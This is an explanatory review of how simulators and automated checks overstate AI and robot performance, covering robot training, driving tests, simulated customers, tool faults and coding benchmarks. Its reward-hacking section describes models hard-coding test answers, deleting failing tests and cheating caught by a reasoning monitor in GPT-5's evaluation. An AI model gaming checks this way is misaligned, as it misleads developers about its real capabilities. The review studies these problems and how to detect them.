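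Hands and arms are harder to train in a simulator, because the robot has to touch many objects of unknown weight and softness, often at several points at once. Results are best when success depends mainly on shape. *Physical AI* describes a model for controlling robot arms that trained first on 630,000 simulated examples and matched a leading model trained largely on real examples. In *Agentic RSR* (2026), an AI agent wrote programs for a robot arm and tested them in a simulated copy of the scene. It solved 10 of 18 tasks in simulation, and 8 of those 10 solutions also worked on the real arm.

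Insertion is less reliable when the fit is tight. The robot hand in *Play2Perfect* inserted a real part in 10 of 10 attempts with 10 millimetres to spare, 9 of 10 with 2 millimetres and 6 of 10 with half a millimetre. Most of its failures, in this task and two others, came in the final moments of contact, when the hand can block the camera's view and the simulated physics is least accurate.

A simulator can rank robot-control systems correctly and still exaggerate how good they are. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) tested five systems on a real desk with a low-cost robot arm and in a simulated copy of that setup. None had trained on data from the real desk, and all attempted the same kinds of task in both places, such as putting a flower pot next to a bottle opener. The simulator ranked the five systems in the same order as the real-world tests, a match that would happen by luck once in 120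 times. But it overstated every system's success rate, by between 9 and 31 percentage points.

A developer could therefore use this simulator to choose a system, but not to tell a customer how often it will work. Even the ranking is uncertain, because the leading system succeeded in 29 of 45 real trials and the policy it uses for grasping succeeded in 24 of 45, a difference that could easily be chance. A simulator that ranks systems well on one set-up also may not do so on another. Hickok cites a study of 1,115 real trials in which SIMPLER, a well-known simulator that had ranked policies well in earlier tests, agreed only weakly with the real results.

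Chen and colleagues found that a comparison between control models gave opposite results in simulation and on a real robot. They measured *jerk*, how abruptly a movement speeds up and slows down, while a robot picked up two bottles. The table shows the jerk of two of the faster models relative to the original, so a figure above 1 means a jerkier movement.

| | DP-Cache-Slow | ProbeFlow |
|---|---|---|
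| Commands from the model, in simulation | 1.45 | 2.16 |
| Movement of the simulated robot | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Movement of the real robot | 1.35 | 1.43 |

Both faster models gave jerkier commands than the original model, but the simulated robot moved slightly more smoothly with them, while the real robot moved much less smoothly. This is probably because the simulator adjusts the timing of each movement before carrying it out, which hides the jitter, while the real robot's motors follow the commands differently. The researchers made this comparison on only one task, but a developer who had looked only at the simulated movements would have wrongly expected the faster models to be gentler on the robot.

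### Testing self-driving cars

For cars, simulators are as important for testing as for training. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, note that a company would have to drive hundreds of millions of kilometres to show with confidence that its cars cause no more deaths than human drivers. A change to the software may require new evidence, and testing on public roads exposes other people to the failures that engineers are looking for.

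A simulated test can mislead in two ways. If simulated traffic is easier than real traffic, the car passes and then fails on the road, which the researchers call *false confidence*. If the simulator contains a fault, such as a badly drawn cyclist that the car cannot recognise, the car fails a test it would pass in reality, and engineers may spend weeks repairing software that works. Both problems occur in practice. Different simulators can give different results for the same driving system, and only some failures found in simulation also happen on physical vehicles.

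Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies that tried to measure or reduce these errors. Of these, 94% included some check of their results, but it was usually narrow. Only 61 studies reported more than one of four kinds of evidence: what the sensors detected, how the driving software behaved, how the vehicle moved, and whether the outcome was safe. Researchers who make simulated camera images look more like real ones, for example, may not have checked whether the car brakes at the same moments as it would on a road.

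## Simulated customers: testing assistants on imitation people

Companies want to test customer-service assistants on thousands of conversations before real customers use them. Paying people to play the customers is slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model instead. The assistant may then do well in these tests partly because the simulated customer is easier to help than a real one.

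### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind, with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In each task, one language model plays the customer, following an instruction that a second model, the assistant, cannot see. The assistant has a written policy to follow and tools, which are small programs that look up or change records in a database. When the conversation ends, another program compares the database with what it should contain.

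In one task the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The instruction also describes her as in debt, sad and very brief. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order. The assistant passes if the only change to the database is the return of the bottle, with the refund going to her credit card, and if its messages include the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

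An exact check like this requires each task to have a single right outcome. If the instruction did not name a payment method, the simulated customer might choose a gift card in one run and PayPal in the next. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each shop task more than 40 times and rewrote the instructions until they were sure no ambiguity remained. They acknowledge that a pass does not guarantee good service. An assistant that returned the bottle without first asking Mei to confirm would break the shop's policy and still pass.

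Repeating the same task also shows how consistent an assistant is. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o passed about 61% of attempts at the shop tasks, but it had only about a 25% chance of passing the same task all eight times it was run. That chance would have been about 2% if all the tasks had been equally hard, so the model must have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

A test like τ-bench can mislead a developer in two ways. The simulated customers may be easier to help than real ones, which is a world gap, and the database check may not match what people would count as good service, which is an objective gap.

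### Easier than real people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for both problems. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks, three per task. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. The assistant was always GPT-5.2.

The assistant passed 63.6% of the time with real people. It passed more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8% of the time. It passed less often with four models trained specially to imitate users or people than it did with real people. Zhou and colleagues think these four models struggled to follow complicated instructions. One of them sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

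The table compares people with GPT-4o in the customer's role.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Containing polite words | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggesting a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The person playing the customer typed only a name and postcode, then a user ID when that failed, and wasn't sure which order it was, so the chat took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and postcode in a full sentence, said upfront that it had no order number, and finished in three turns. In an airline task, the assistant opened the wrong booking. The person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and had the assistant add three bags to a booking for a different trip.

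Simulated customers also tend to ask for everything at once. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 146 people with simulated users on tasks such as planning a trip or a meal. People usually worked step by step, while the simulated users more often requested a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts. If an assistant is bad at asking follow-up questions, that weakness would have little effect on its results in tests with such users.

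### How the similarity score is built

Zhou and colleagues combine the differences into a score from 0 to 100. For each measured behaviour, such as the share of polite messages, they compare the model's value $M$ with the human value $H$:

$$\text{similarity} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

About 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 48. Only 1.0% of its messages were very short, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 7. The researchers average these scores within four groups: style, information given, clarification and reactions to errors.

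A fifth part compares how often the assistant passes. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty and calculate

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b w_b\,\big|p_{\text{sim}}(b) - p_{\text{people}}(b)\big|$$

where $w_b$ is the share of tasks at level $b$ and each $p$ is the assistant's pass rate there. The sixth part compares the ratings that people and models give the assistant afterwards. The final score is the plain average of the six parts.

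The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Style and ratings account for about two-thirds of that difference. On pass rates alone, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88.1, not far below the 91.9 that groups of people scored against one another.

The score could miss a lot. It finds most behaviours by matching words, so a sarcastic "thanks a lot" counts as polite. Its measure of reactions to errors counts angry words in any message, whether or not the assistant has just made a mistake. It also compares averages, so if half of all customers wrote 2 words per message and half wrote 22, a model that always wrote 12 would match their average length even though it resembled none of them.

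The formula also gives the same score to any two percentages in the same ratio, so 1% against 3% and 20% against 60% both score 50, though the second difference would probably affect an assistant far more. Dash use counts towards style, although it can hardly make a customer harder to help.

A higher overall score does not always mean better predictions. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 overall and GPT-4o 71.2, but GPT-4o's calibration error was much smaller, at 0.096 against 0.172. A developer who mainly wants to know how often an assistant will succeed should look at calibration error separately.

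### Inflated ratings and the database check

Simulated customers also generally rated the assistant higher than people did. GPT-5.1's rating for how human-like the assistant was exceeded people's by 55% of the length of the scale, and its overall rating was higher by 18%. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the task had succeeded.

The database check matched people's judgements poorly. In 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, the person said the assistant had succeeded. In 33% of those that passed, the person reported failure or only partial success. People's ratings of efficiency, smoothness and other qualities were nearly the same whether the conversation passed or failed.

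These disagreements do not show that the check was wrong each time. A customer cannot see the database, and may leave happy although the refund went to the wrong card. A participant who misread the instruction could ask for the wrong lamp, get it and be satisfied, while the check recorded a failure. Some of the tasks and checks also contain errors that other researchers found later. Still, a company that reported only the pass rate would know little about how its customers felt. (Test suites that judge computer code can also pass bad work and fail good work.)

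### Participants in four countries

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated customers predict results for different groups of people. It used only the shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the assistant. When only the model playing the customer changed, the assistant's pass rate on all 115 tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company could appear to improve its assistant by about 9 percentage points just by switching to another simulated customer.

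The researchers then chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. They based a task's level on how often the assistant had passed it in five runs with GPT-4o as the customer. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four of the tasks.

The assistant passed 45.2% of the time with American participants and 50.0% with the simulated customer. These averages were close because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On moderately difficult tasks, which the assistant had passed in 60% of simulated runs, it passed 39.0% of the time with people. On the hardest tasks, which it had never passed in simulation, it passed 30.8% of the time with people.

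The result for the hardest tasks is probably exaggerated. An assistant with a true pass rate of 30% on a task will fail all five runs about 17% of the time, and the researchers would then classify the task as one of the hardest. And a simulated rate of zero can't be too high, only too low. A simulated rate of 60% could be either, so the 21-point drop at that level is better evidence, though it comes from only three tasks.

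The average also doesn't show the large differences between groups of people. The assistant passed 50.6% of the time with White Americans who mostly spoke Standard American English, and 39.4% with Black Americans who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 people were in the older Black American group. The calibration error was 11.7 points for Standard American English and 20.3 for African American Vernacular English. Differences between the countries were small enough to be due to chance.

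Both studies found that simulated customers were much more polite than people and that the choice of model changed the assistant's results. But Zhou and colleagues found that most general-purpose models made the assistant look better overall, while Seshadri and colleagues found errors in both directions. The studies also disagree about message length, which Seshadri and colleagues found was similar on average for people and simulated customers. The studies used different assistants, tasks and instructions, and Seshadri and colleagues removed personality descriptions such as "detail-oriented", so it is hard to tell which of these differences explains the disagreement.

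In both studies the human participants were playing assigned roles, which people can do badly. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those in simulation. Some of those people may have misread or forgotten part of their instructions, whereas real customers have no instructions to follow. But someone who has really lost $54 may be angrier, or give up sooner, than someone paid to pretend.

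Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to discard conversations in which the participant played the role badly. This filter may well have removed some of the careless or confused behaviour that makes real customers difficult, so their figures could understate the gap.

### Software that always works

τ-bench also simulates the software that assistants use. Its tools respond the same way every time, while real ones sometimes time out or return nonsense. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) added 22 kinds of fault to 199 short tool-using tasks and tested 21 models. They based each fault on a problem reported in real software or on published research.

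Typing errors and rewording lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Temporary errors, such as a time-out on the first attempt, lowered it by about 30 points, and misleading tool names and descriptions lowered it by about 40. Models often chose a tool whose name suggested that it was fast or cheap, even when the description listed a higher cost. The right response to a temporary error was to try again, but in nearly half of its failures, one small model just told the user that the tool had failed.

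Every one of these tests included a fault, so the drops don't predict the loss in ordinary use. Suppose 2% of tool calls time out, and a task's score drops 30 points if any of its calls do. A task with one call would lose 0.6 points on average. A task with 20 calls would have a 33% chance of at least one time-out, so it would lose about 10 points on average.

The researchers also used domain randomisation, a technique from robotics, to train a small model on tasks with varied faults. After this training, temporary errors lowered the model's score by 23.1 points instead of 31.5, apparently because it had learned to keep trying, although the training had included no temporary errors. Most of the models in the study were small by current standards, but larger ones were not consistently more robust.

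Results on websites show a similar drop. *WebChoreArena* (2025) tested three models on tedious tasks on simulated sites, then on 70 such tasks on real ones. GPT-5's success rate fell from 48.3% on the simulated sites to 31.4% on the real ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 36.8% to 24.3%. GPT-4o did badly on both, with 3.4% on the simulated sites and 5.7% on the real ones. The models ranked in the same order on both, much as a robot simulator can rank systems correctly while exaggerating how good they are.

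The tasks were not identical, so some of the difference may come from their difficulty. Real sites also change their content and block automated visitors. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that a failure on a live site can reflect the agent's limits, the site's restrictions, or both.

One way to separate these causes is to add realistic disruptions to a controlled simulation. *WebForge* (2026) adds pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays to its simulated sites. *AndroidReality* (2026) disrupts a simulated phone but keeps the original tasks and success check, so its designers can attribute a lower score to the disruption.

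### Chinese requests and English tools

Sometimes a model understands the customer perfectly and the software still rejects its request. Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Execution*, translated the requests in an English test of tool use into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo, a Nigerian language. They left the tools in English. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, list the resulting error rates:

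| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

Suppose a user asks in Chinese for the weather in New York. The model picks the right tool, a weather service, and the right city. But it copies the city's Chinese name from the request, and the call fails because the tool expects the English name.

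Luo and colleagues confirmed this explanation by translating everything except the words the tool needed. Errors fell sharply, and some models did at least as well as they had in English. With Igbo, however, models seldom copied Igbo words into the tool but misunderstood the requests more often.

The test requires an exact match, so it also rejects English phrases that mean the same as the expected one. A real weather service might well accept the Chinese name, so the 28.5% figure could be too high. But where the software is as strict as the test, an assistant that looks reliable in English could fail a Chinese speaker about twice as often.

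Luo and colleagues tried three simple fixes. They told the models to fill in values in English, translated the requests beforehand, or translated the values afterwards. For Chinese and Hindi, each method reduced the copying, but none brought errors down to the English level. Translation can also introduce mismatches, such as turning "queen-size bed" into "large bed". Further training looks more promising. Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, found that training on correct examples substantially improved both the language of the values and the accuracy of the calls, and that reinforcement learning added little.

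### Making simulated tests more reliable

The easiest remedy is to test the assistant with customers simulated by several different models. If it does well with only one model, the result probably depends on how that model behaves. But most of the general-purpose models that Zhou and colleagues tested erred in the same direction, and averaging across models cannot remove an error they share.

Developers can also adjust simulated customers to match real conversations, but the evidence that this works is mixed so far. When Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% among real people. But the model then expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

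When Seshadri and colleagues told GPT-4o to be less polite, its results became more accurate for Indian and Kenyan participants but less accurate for speakers of Standard American English. Giving it a local name and city improved accuracy for India but reduced it for Kenya. Training on many human conversations might work better than instructions, provided developers test the result on different people and tasks.

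The most dependable remedy is to have people repeat some of the tests. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing assistants broadly in simulation, then giving people a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to see whether the ranking holds. The correction for simulated robot scores would also work here if developers test a random sample of tasks with both simulated customers and people. With only 100 human conversations, the corrected pass rate could be off by about 10 points. That is accurate enough to reveal a large inflation but not to rank two similar assistants.

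Even this only predicts results with people playing a role. A company could also let the assistant serve a small random share of its real customers. It could then no longer check results exactly, because nobody has written down in advance what each customer wants. It would have to judge success from complaints, repeat calls and the conversations.

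## Code and mathematics: training on answers a program can check

A program can check a proof or run tests on code, though it cannot reliably tell whether a real customer got what they wanted. Language models can therefore be trained in mathematics and coding on results almost as exact as those AlphaZero got from self-play, and they have improved at both very quickly. How much this helps elsewhere depends on how reliably passing a check indicates good work, and on whether the skill carries over to tasks that no program can check.

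### Two kinds of reward

Reinforcement learning trains a language model much as it trains a program to play a game. The model receives a request $x$, writes a response $y$ and gets a reward. Training then raises the probability of responses whose reward was higher than expected and lowers the probability of the others.

One source of reward is a *verifier*, a program that checks whether the answer is right. For a mathematics problem with a known answer $a(x)$, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward*, write the reward as

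$$r_{\text{ver}}(x,y) = \mathbf{1}\big[\text{ans}(y) \equiv a(x)\big]$$

For a mathematics problem, the reward is 1 if the final answer in the response is equivalent to the known answer and 0 otherwise, so an answer of 0.5 gets a reward of 1 when the known answer is 1/2. The working doesn't affect the reward, so a model that makes two mistakes that cancel out gets the same reward as one that solves the problem properly.

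Most requests have no known answer. Nobody can write down the one correct reply to someone who wants advice about a difficult colleague. Here developers use a *reward model*, a network that learns to score responses from human preferences. People look at two responses and pick the better one, and training adjusts the network until its scores predict their choices. In the usual formula, a person prefers a response with score $r_1$ to one with score $r_2$ with probability

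$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points means 88%. The language model then learns to make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score and $\pi_\theta$ is the language model in training. The KL term measures how far the language model's responses have drifted from those of an earlier copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that drift is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only a proxy for what people like. A language model that drifts far may learn to produce strange responses that the reward model scores too highly, just as robots learned grips that worked only in the simulator.

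### From proofs to prose

How far we can trust a check depends on the task.

| Task | Usual check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Proof checker | A theorem that differs from the one intended |
| Problem with a known answer | Comparison with that answer | Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| Change to a program | Set of tests | Faults that no test covers, and code that is hard to maintain |
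| Essay or advice | Reward model or human reader | Whatever the raters overlook or disagree about |

For a formal proof, someone writes the theorem and every step of the argument in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from the ones before. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. At one line a second without a break, the long version would take a person about 200 days to read and the short one 21 hours. Nobody has to read either version to know that the proof is valid, and shortening it was safe, because the program can check each version from start to finish.

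An exact check matters most when right answers are rare. If only one attempt in 1,000 is right and a check lets through 1% of the wrong ones, only about 9% of the attempts that pass are right. A proof checker lets through almost no wrong proofs, so a model can make a million attempts at a hard theorem and keep the only one that works. A check with a 1% error rate would let through about 10,000 wrong proofs as well.

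But the checker verifies only that a proof establishes the theorem as written. Suppose a mathematician wants a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, as 11 and 13 do. She writes that for any number, however large, there are primes $p$ and $q$ above it that differ by at most 2, but forgets to require that $p$ and $q$ be different. The same prime can then serve as both, so a model could prove the statement in a few lines from the ancient result that there are infinitely many primes. The checker would accept the proof, but the mathematician would have learned nothing about pairs of primes that differ by two. A person still has to check the statement and its definitions, although these are usually far shorter than the proof.

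### Code that passes its tests

A software test runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one. It covers only the cases its author thought of, and it seldom measures whether other programmers can understand the code.

The best-known coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a problem and the project's code from before the problem was fixed. It must change the code to pass tests that the model cannot see. Some of these tests fail until the problem is fixed, while others check that nothing else has broken.

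In a study published in March 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examined how well these tests predict whether a real project would accept a change. It recruited four active maintainers, the people who make that decision, from three of the 12 projects. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, the newest from late 2025, and 47 written by humans for the same tasks, without knowing which were which. Of the AI changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31 to see whether the tests had failed any good ones.

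Every one of the 47 human changes had gone into the real project years before, yet the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers differ in taste, and standards change. If METR had ignored this, it would have blamed the models for rejections that a good human programmer would also have received. It therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by the human rate:

$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{share of tasks with an accepted change}}{0.68}$$

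If maintainers accepted a model's changes on 34% of tasks, its adjusted rate would be 50%. The models' test scores averaged 24 percentage points above their adjusted rates and 35 points above their unadjusted rates. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

The adjustment rests on only 47 reviews of human changes. With so few, the measured rate could easily be 68% by chance when the true rate was 55% or 80%. METR's margin of error for the gap, about 5 points either way, doesn't include this uncertainty. A lower human rate would make the gap smaller, but the rate would have to be far lower to close it.

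The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, and many concerned quality, such as long-winded code or a style that did not fit the project. Some changes broke other parts of the program, and some did not solve the problem at all, although they had passed tests written to detect that. GPT-5's code was noticeably worse in quality than that of the Anthropic models in the study. Newer models did better both with the maintainers and on the tests. Their acceptance rate seemed to rise about 10 points a year more slowly than their test scores, but METR considers this weak evidence, and the difference was much smaller when it counted only models that were the best available when released.

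The models had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer normally gets comments from a maintainer and sends a corrected version. Many of the complaints about style look easy to fix that way, or with better initial instructions, so METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. METR also made the task easier in one respect by telling the maintainers to overlook the lack of new tests. The study measured the objective gap, which here is the difference between passing the tests and satisfying a maintainer with a first draft.

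### Tests that fail correct code

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI put SWE-bench Verified together in 2024 with the help of expert programmers. It later audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each task. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

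The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was that the tests required details irrelevant to the problem. In one task, the tests loaded a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned. A programmer who solved the problem correctly but gave the function a different name would have failed. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests checked work that the description had left out. For example, one original change fixed three separate faults, and the benchmark described only one of them but tested all three.

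OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model kept failing them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 tasks, about 16% of the 500. METR's maintainers found only one task out of 27 where the tests had rejected a good change. The two results are compatible because METR did not limit its sample to tasks that a strong model kept failing, and many of the failed changes in its sample were probably wrong.

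Some of the answers were also in the models' training data. The tasks come from public projects, and every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of the original human fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One of them required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly specify. The model's reasoning included the fact that the real project had added a setting with that name around that time.

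OpenAI recommended switching to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents and a researcher found 200 of the 731 tasks broken, human engineers found 249, and OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall. If that estimate is right, only about 70% of the tasks are sound, so a model that passes 80.3% must have passed many broken ones, whether because their tests were too weak, it remembered the answers or it guessed what the tests required.

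A score on such a benchmark can therefore be too high for some reasons and too low for others, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel. The human engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, more than twice the agents' 4.1%. Weak tests are the more dangerous fault when developers use the tests for training as well as measurement.

### Reward hacking

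*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward without doing the task the designers intended. Suppose a model has to write a function that recognises leap years, and the tests try 1900, 2023 and 2024. A function that stores the right answers for those three years passes and earns a reward of 1, just like a function that implements the actual rule. If storing the answers is easier, training may well strengthen that habit, which will then turn up in other tasks with weak tests. A model that can edit the test files can also delete the test that fails.

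METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes its evaluation of GPT-5 before release, in which a second AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning and detected many cases of cheating. Counting these runs as successes would have overestimated what the model could do.

Reading a model's reasoning helps developers catch cheating because a cheat and an honest solution can earn the same score through steps that look different. This works only as long as the reasoning shows what the model is doing. Developers can also keep some tests out of training and compare the pass rates. If a model passes 95% of the tests it trained on and 60% of the held-out tests for the same tasks, it has probably learned something specific to the training tests.

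Reward models can have the same problem. If the people who supplied the preferences tended to favour longer answers, a language model can raise its score by padding its answers. Proof checkers don't have this weakness, but a carelessly written theorem can create a similar one, because a model that searches for the easiest proof will find any loophole in the theorem's statement.

### Does training on mathematics improve conversation?

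Even a faultless verifier can check only part of what people want from a language model, so it matters whether training on checkable tasks also improves the rest. Comparisons of existing models cannot answer this question, because developers usually change the requests and the reward together, using a verifier for mathematics and a reward model for conversation. If one of the resulting models is better at chat, either the requests or the reward could be the cause.

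Yin and colleagues varied the kind of request and the source of the reward separately. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. They trained each version on about 5,000 requests, using the same reinforcement learning method for the same number of rounds. The requests were competition mathematics, questions from many school and university subjects, or ordinary chat. The reward came from a verifier or from a reward model that was never given a correct answer.

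The table gives results on three tests. MATH500 has 500 competition math problems, and HumanEval has short programming tasks. AlpacaEval tests conversation by having an AI judge compare the model's responses with those of a fixed reference model. Its score is the share of comparisons the model wins, adjusted for response length.

| Training requests | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
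| None | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Many subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on one kind of task clearly improved performance on another. Training on mathematics raised the programming score by 24 points, although the mathematics requests contained almost no programming. Training on chat improved the mathematics score about as much as training on mathematics did. The two resulting scores, 79.8 and 79.2, differ by three problems out of 500.

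In conversation, the version trained on mathematics with a verifier won 29.9% of its comparisons, up from 4.3% before that training, while the version trained on chat won 61.2%. Some of the rise to 29.9% probably came from learning to answer a request at all, which the original model had not been trained to do. Using more checkable questions did not seem to help, since another model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many won only 30.3%.

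The difference between the two rewards probably explains this asymmetry. People who compare chat responses usually prefer correct ones, so a reward model trained on their choices will partly reward correctness. A verifier gives a 1 to any response with the right final answer, however baffling the explanation, so nothing in training favours clarity. The effect also depends on the requests. Switching from the verifier to the reward model added almost 13 points on AlpacaEval with the wider set of questions, but only 4 with competition mathematics, perhaps because good solutions to such a problem do not differ much except in the answer.

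It is less clear that the models learned new mathematics. After training on only 1,000 chat requests, the model already scored 76.4 on MATH500 and 83.5 on HumanEval, and further training changed these scores little. That is hardly enough data to teach a model to program, so the training more likely taught it to make better use of what it had absorbed from its original training text. Still, the gain was more than better formatting, since reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% to about 20% and badly formatted answers were rare from the start.

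The chat results are hard to interpret because the judges were AI models. The judge in the table was an older Qwen model. When the researchers gave the same responses to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the win rate of the chat-trained version fell from 61.2% to 21.9%, and that of the mathematics-trained version fell from 29.9% to 8.9%. The chat-trained version still led, but by 13 points instead of 31. An AI judge may also have some of the same preferences as the reward model, in which case part of the lead reflects those preferences rather than human judgment. The chat-trained version still led on another chat test after a correction for length and formatting.

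The pattern also held for a model twice the size and with two smaller reward models. But all of these models are tiny by current standards, and they answered single requests without extended reasoning. The experiment did not test what happens when a leading model trains for months on tasks that take hours.

Developers can use both rewards. Yin and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with a verifier and then on chat with a reward model. It scored 83.2 on MATH500, the best result of any 4-billion-weight version, and 48.8 on AlpacaEval.

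### Checkable tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR has recently compared the two kinds of task in leading models. Its best-known measure, the *time horizon*, is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. On METR's original tasks, the time horizon doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. METR has since added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

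METR also set tasks that a program cannot score. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But models are improving at this kind of work too. Their test designs had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, while those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar".

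That improvement is evidence that general skill carries over. If training on checkable tasks taught only tricks for passing checks, we would have little reason to expect test design to improve alongside coding. The small-model experiment also supports this view, since chat training improved mathematics and mathematics training improved programming. Agents have also improved at work inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight.

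None of this shows that the verifier improved the models' judgement. Leading models also train with reward models and on more and more text, and either could explain the improvement.

Critics reply that the measurements themselves favour tasks a program can score. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's researchers acknowledging that automatic scoring made their original tasks less open-ended and reduced the need for value judgements. The choice of tasks can also exaggerate progress. AI agents did better on MirrorCode, a newer set of coding tasks, than on METR's older ones, and *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* cites two explanations that METR has suggested. The new tasks come with a precise specification that a program can check, and AI companies may already be training on similar ones. If companies train and evaluators test mostly on tasks a program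 can score, test results will rise faster than usefulness.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam tried to measure the difference with the companies' own data. He calculates that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's tasks would put these task lengths at roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

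Some of that difference comes from how people measure time. METR's figures are based on how long a task takes a skilled programmer who is new to it, and an expert who knows the code could be up to ten times faster. Even after adjusting for a factor of ten, a gap of three or four times remains. Agents evidently fail at short real tasks more often than the benchmark results suggest, possibly because real requests are vaguer or depend on things nobody wrote down.

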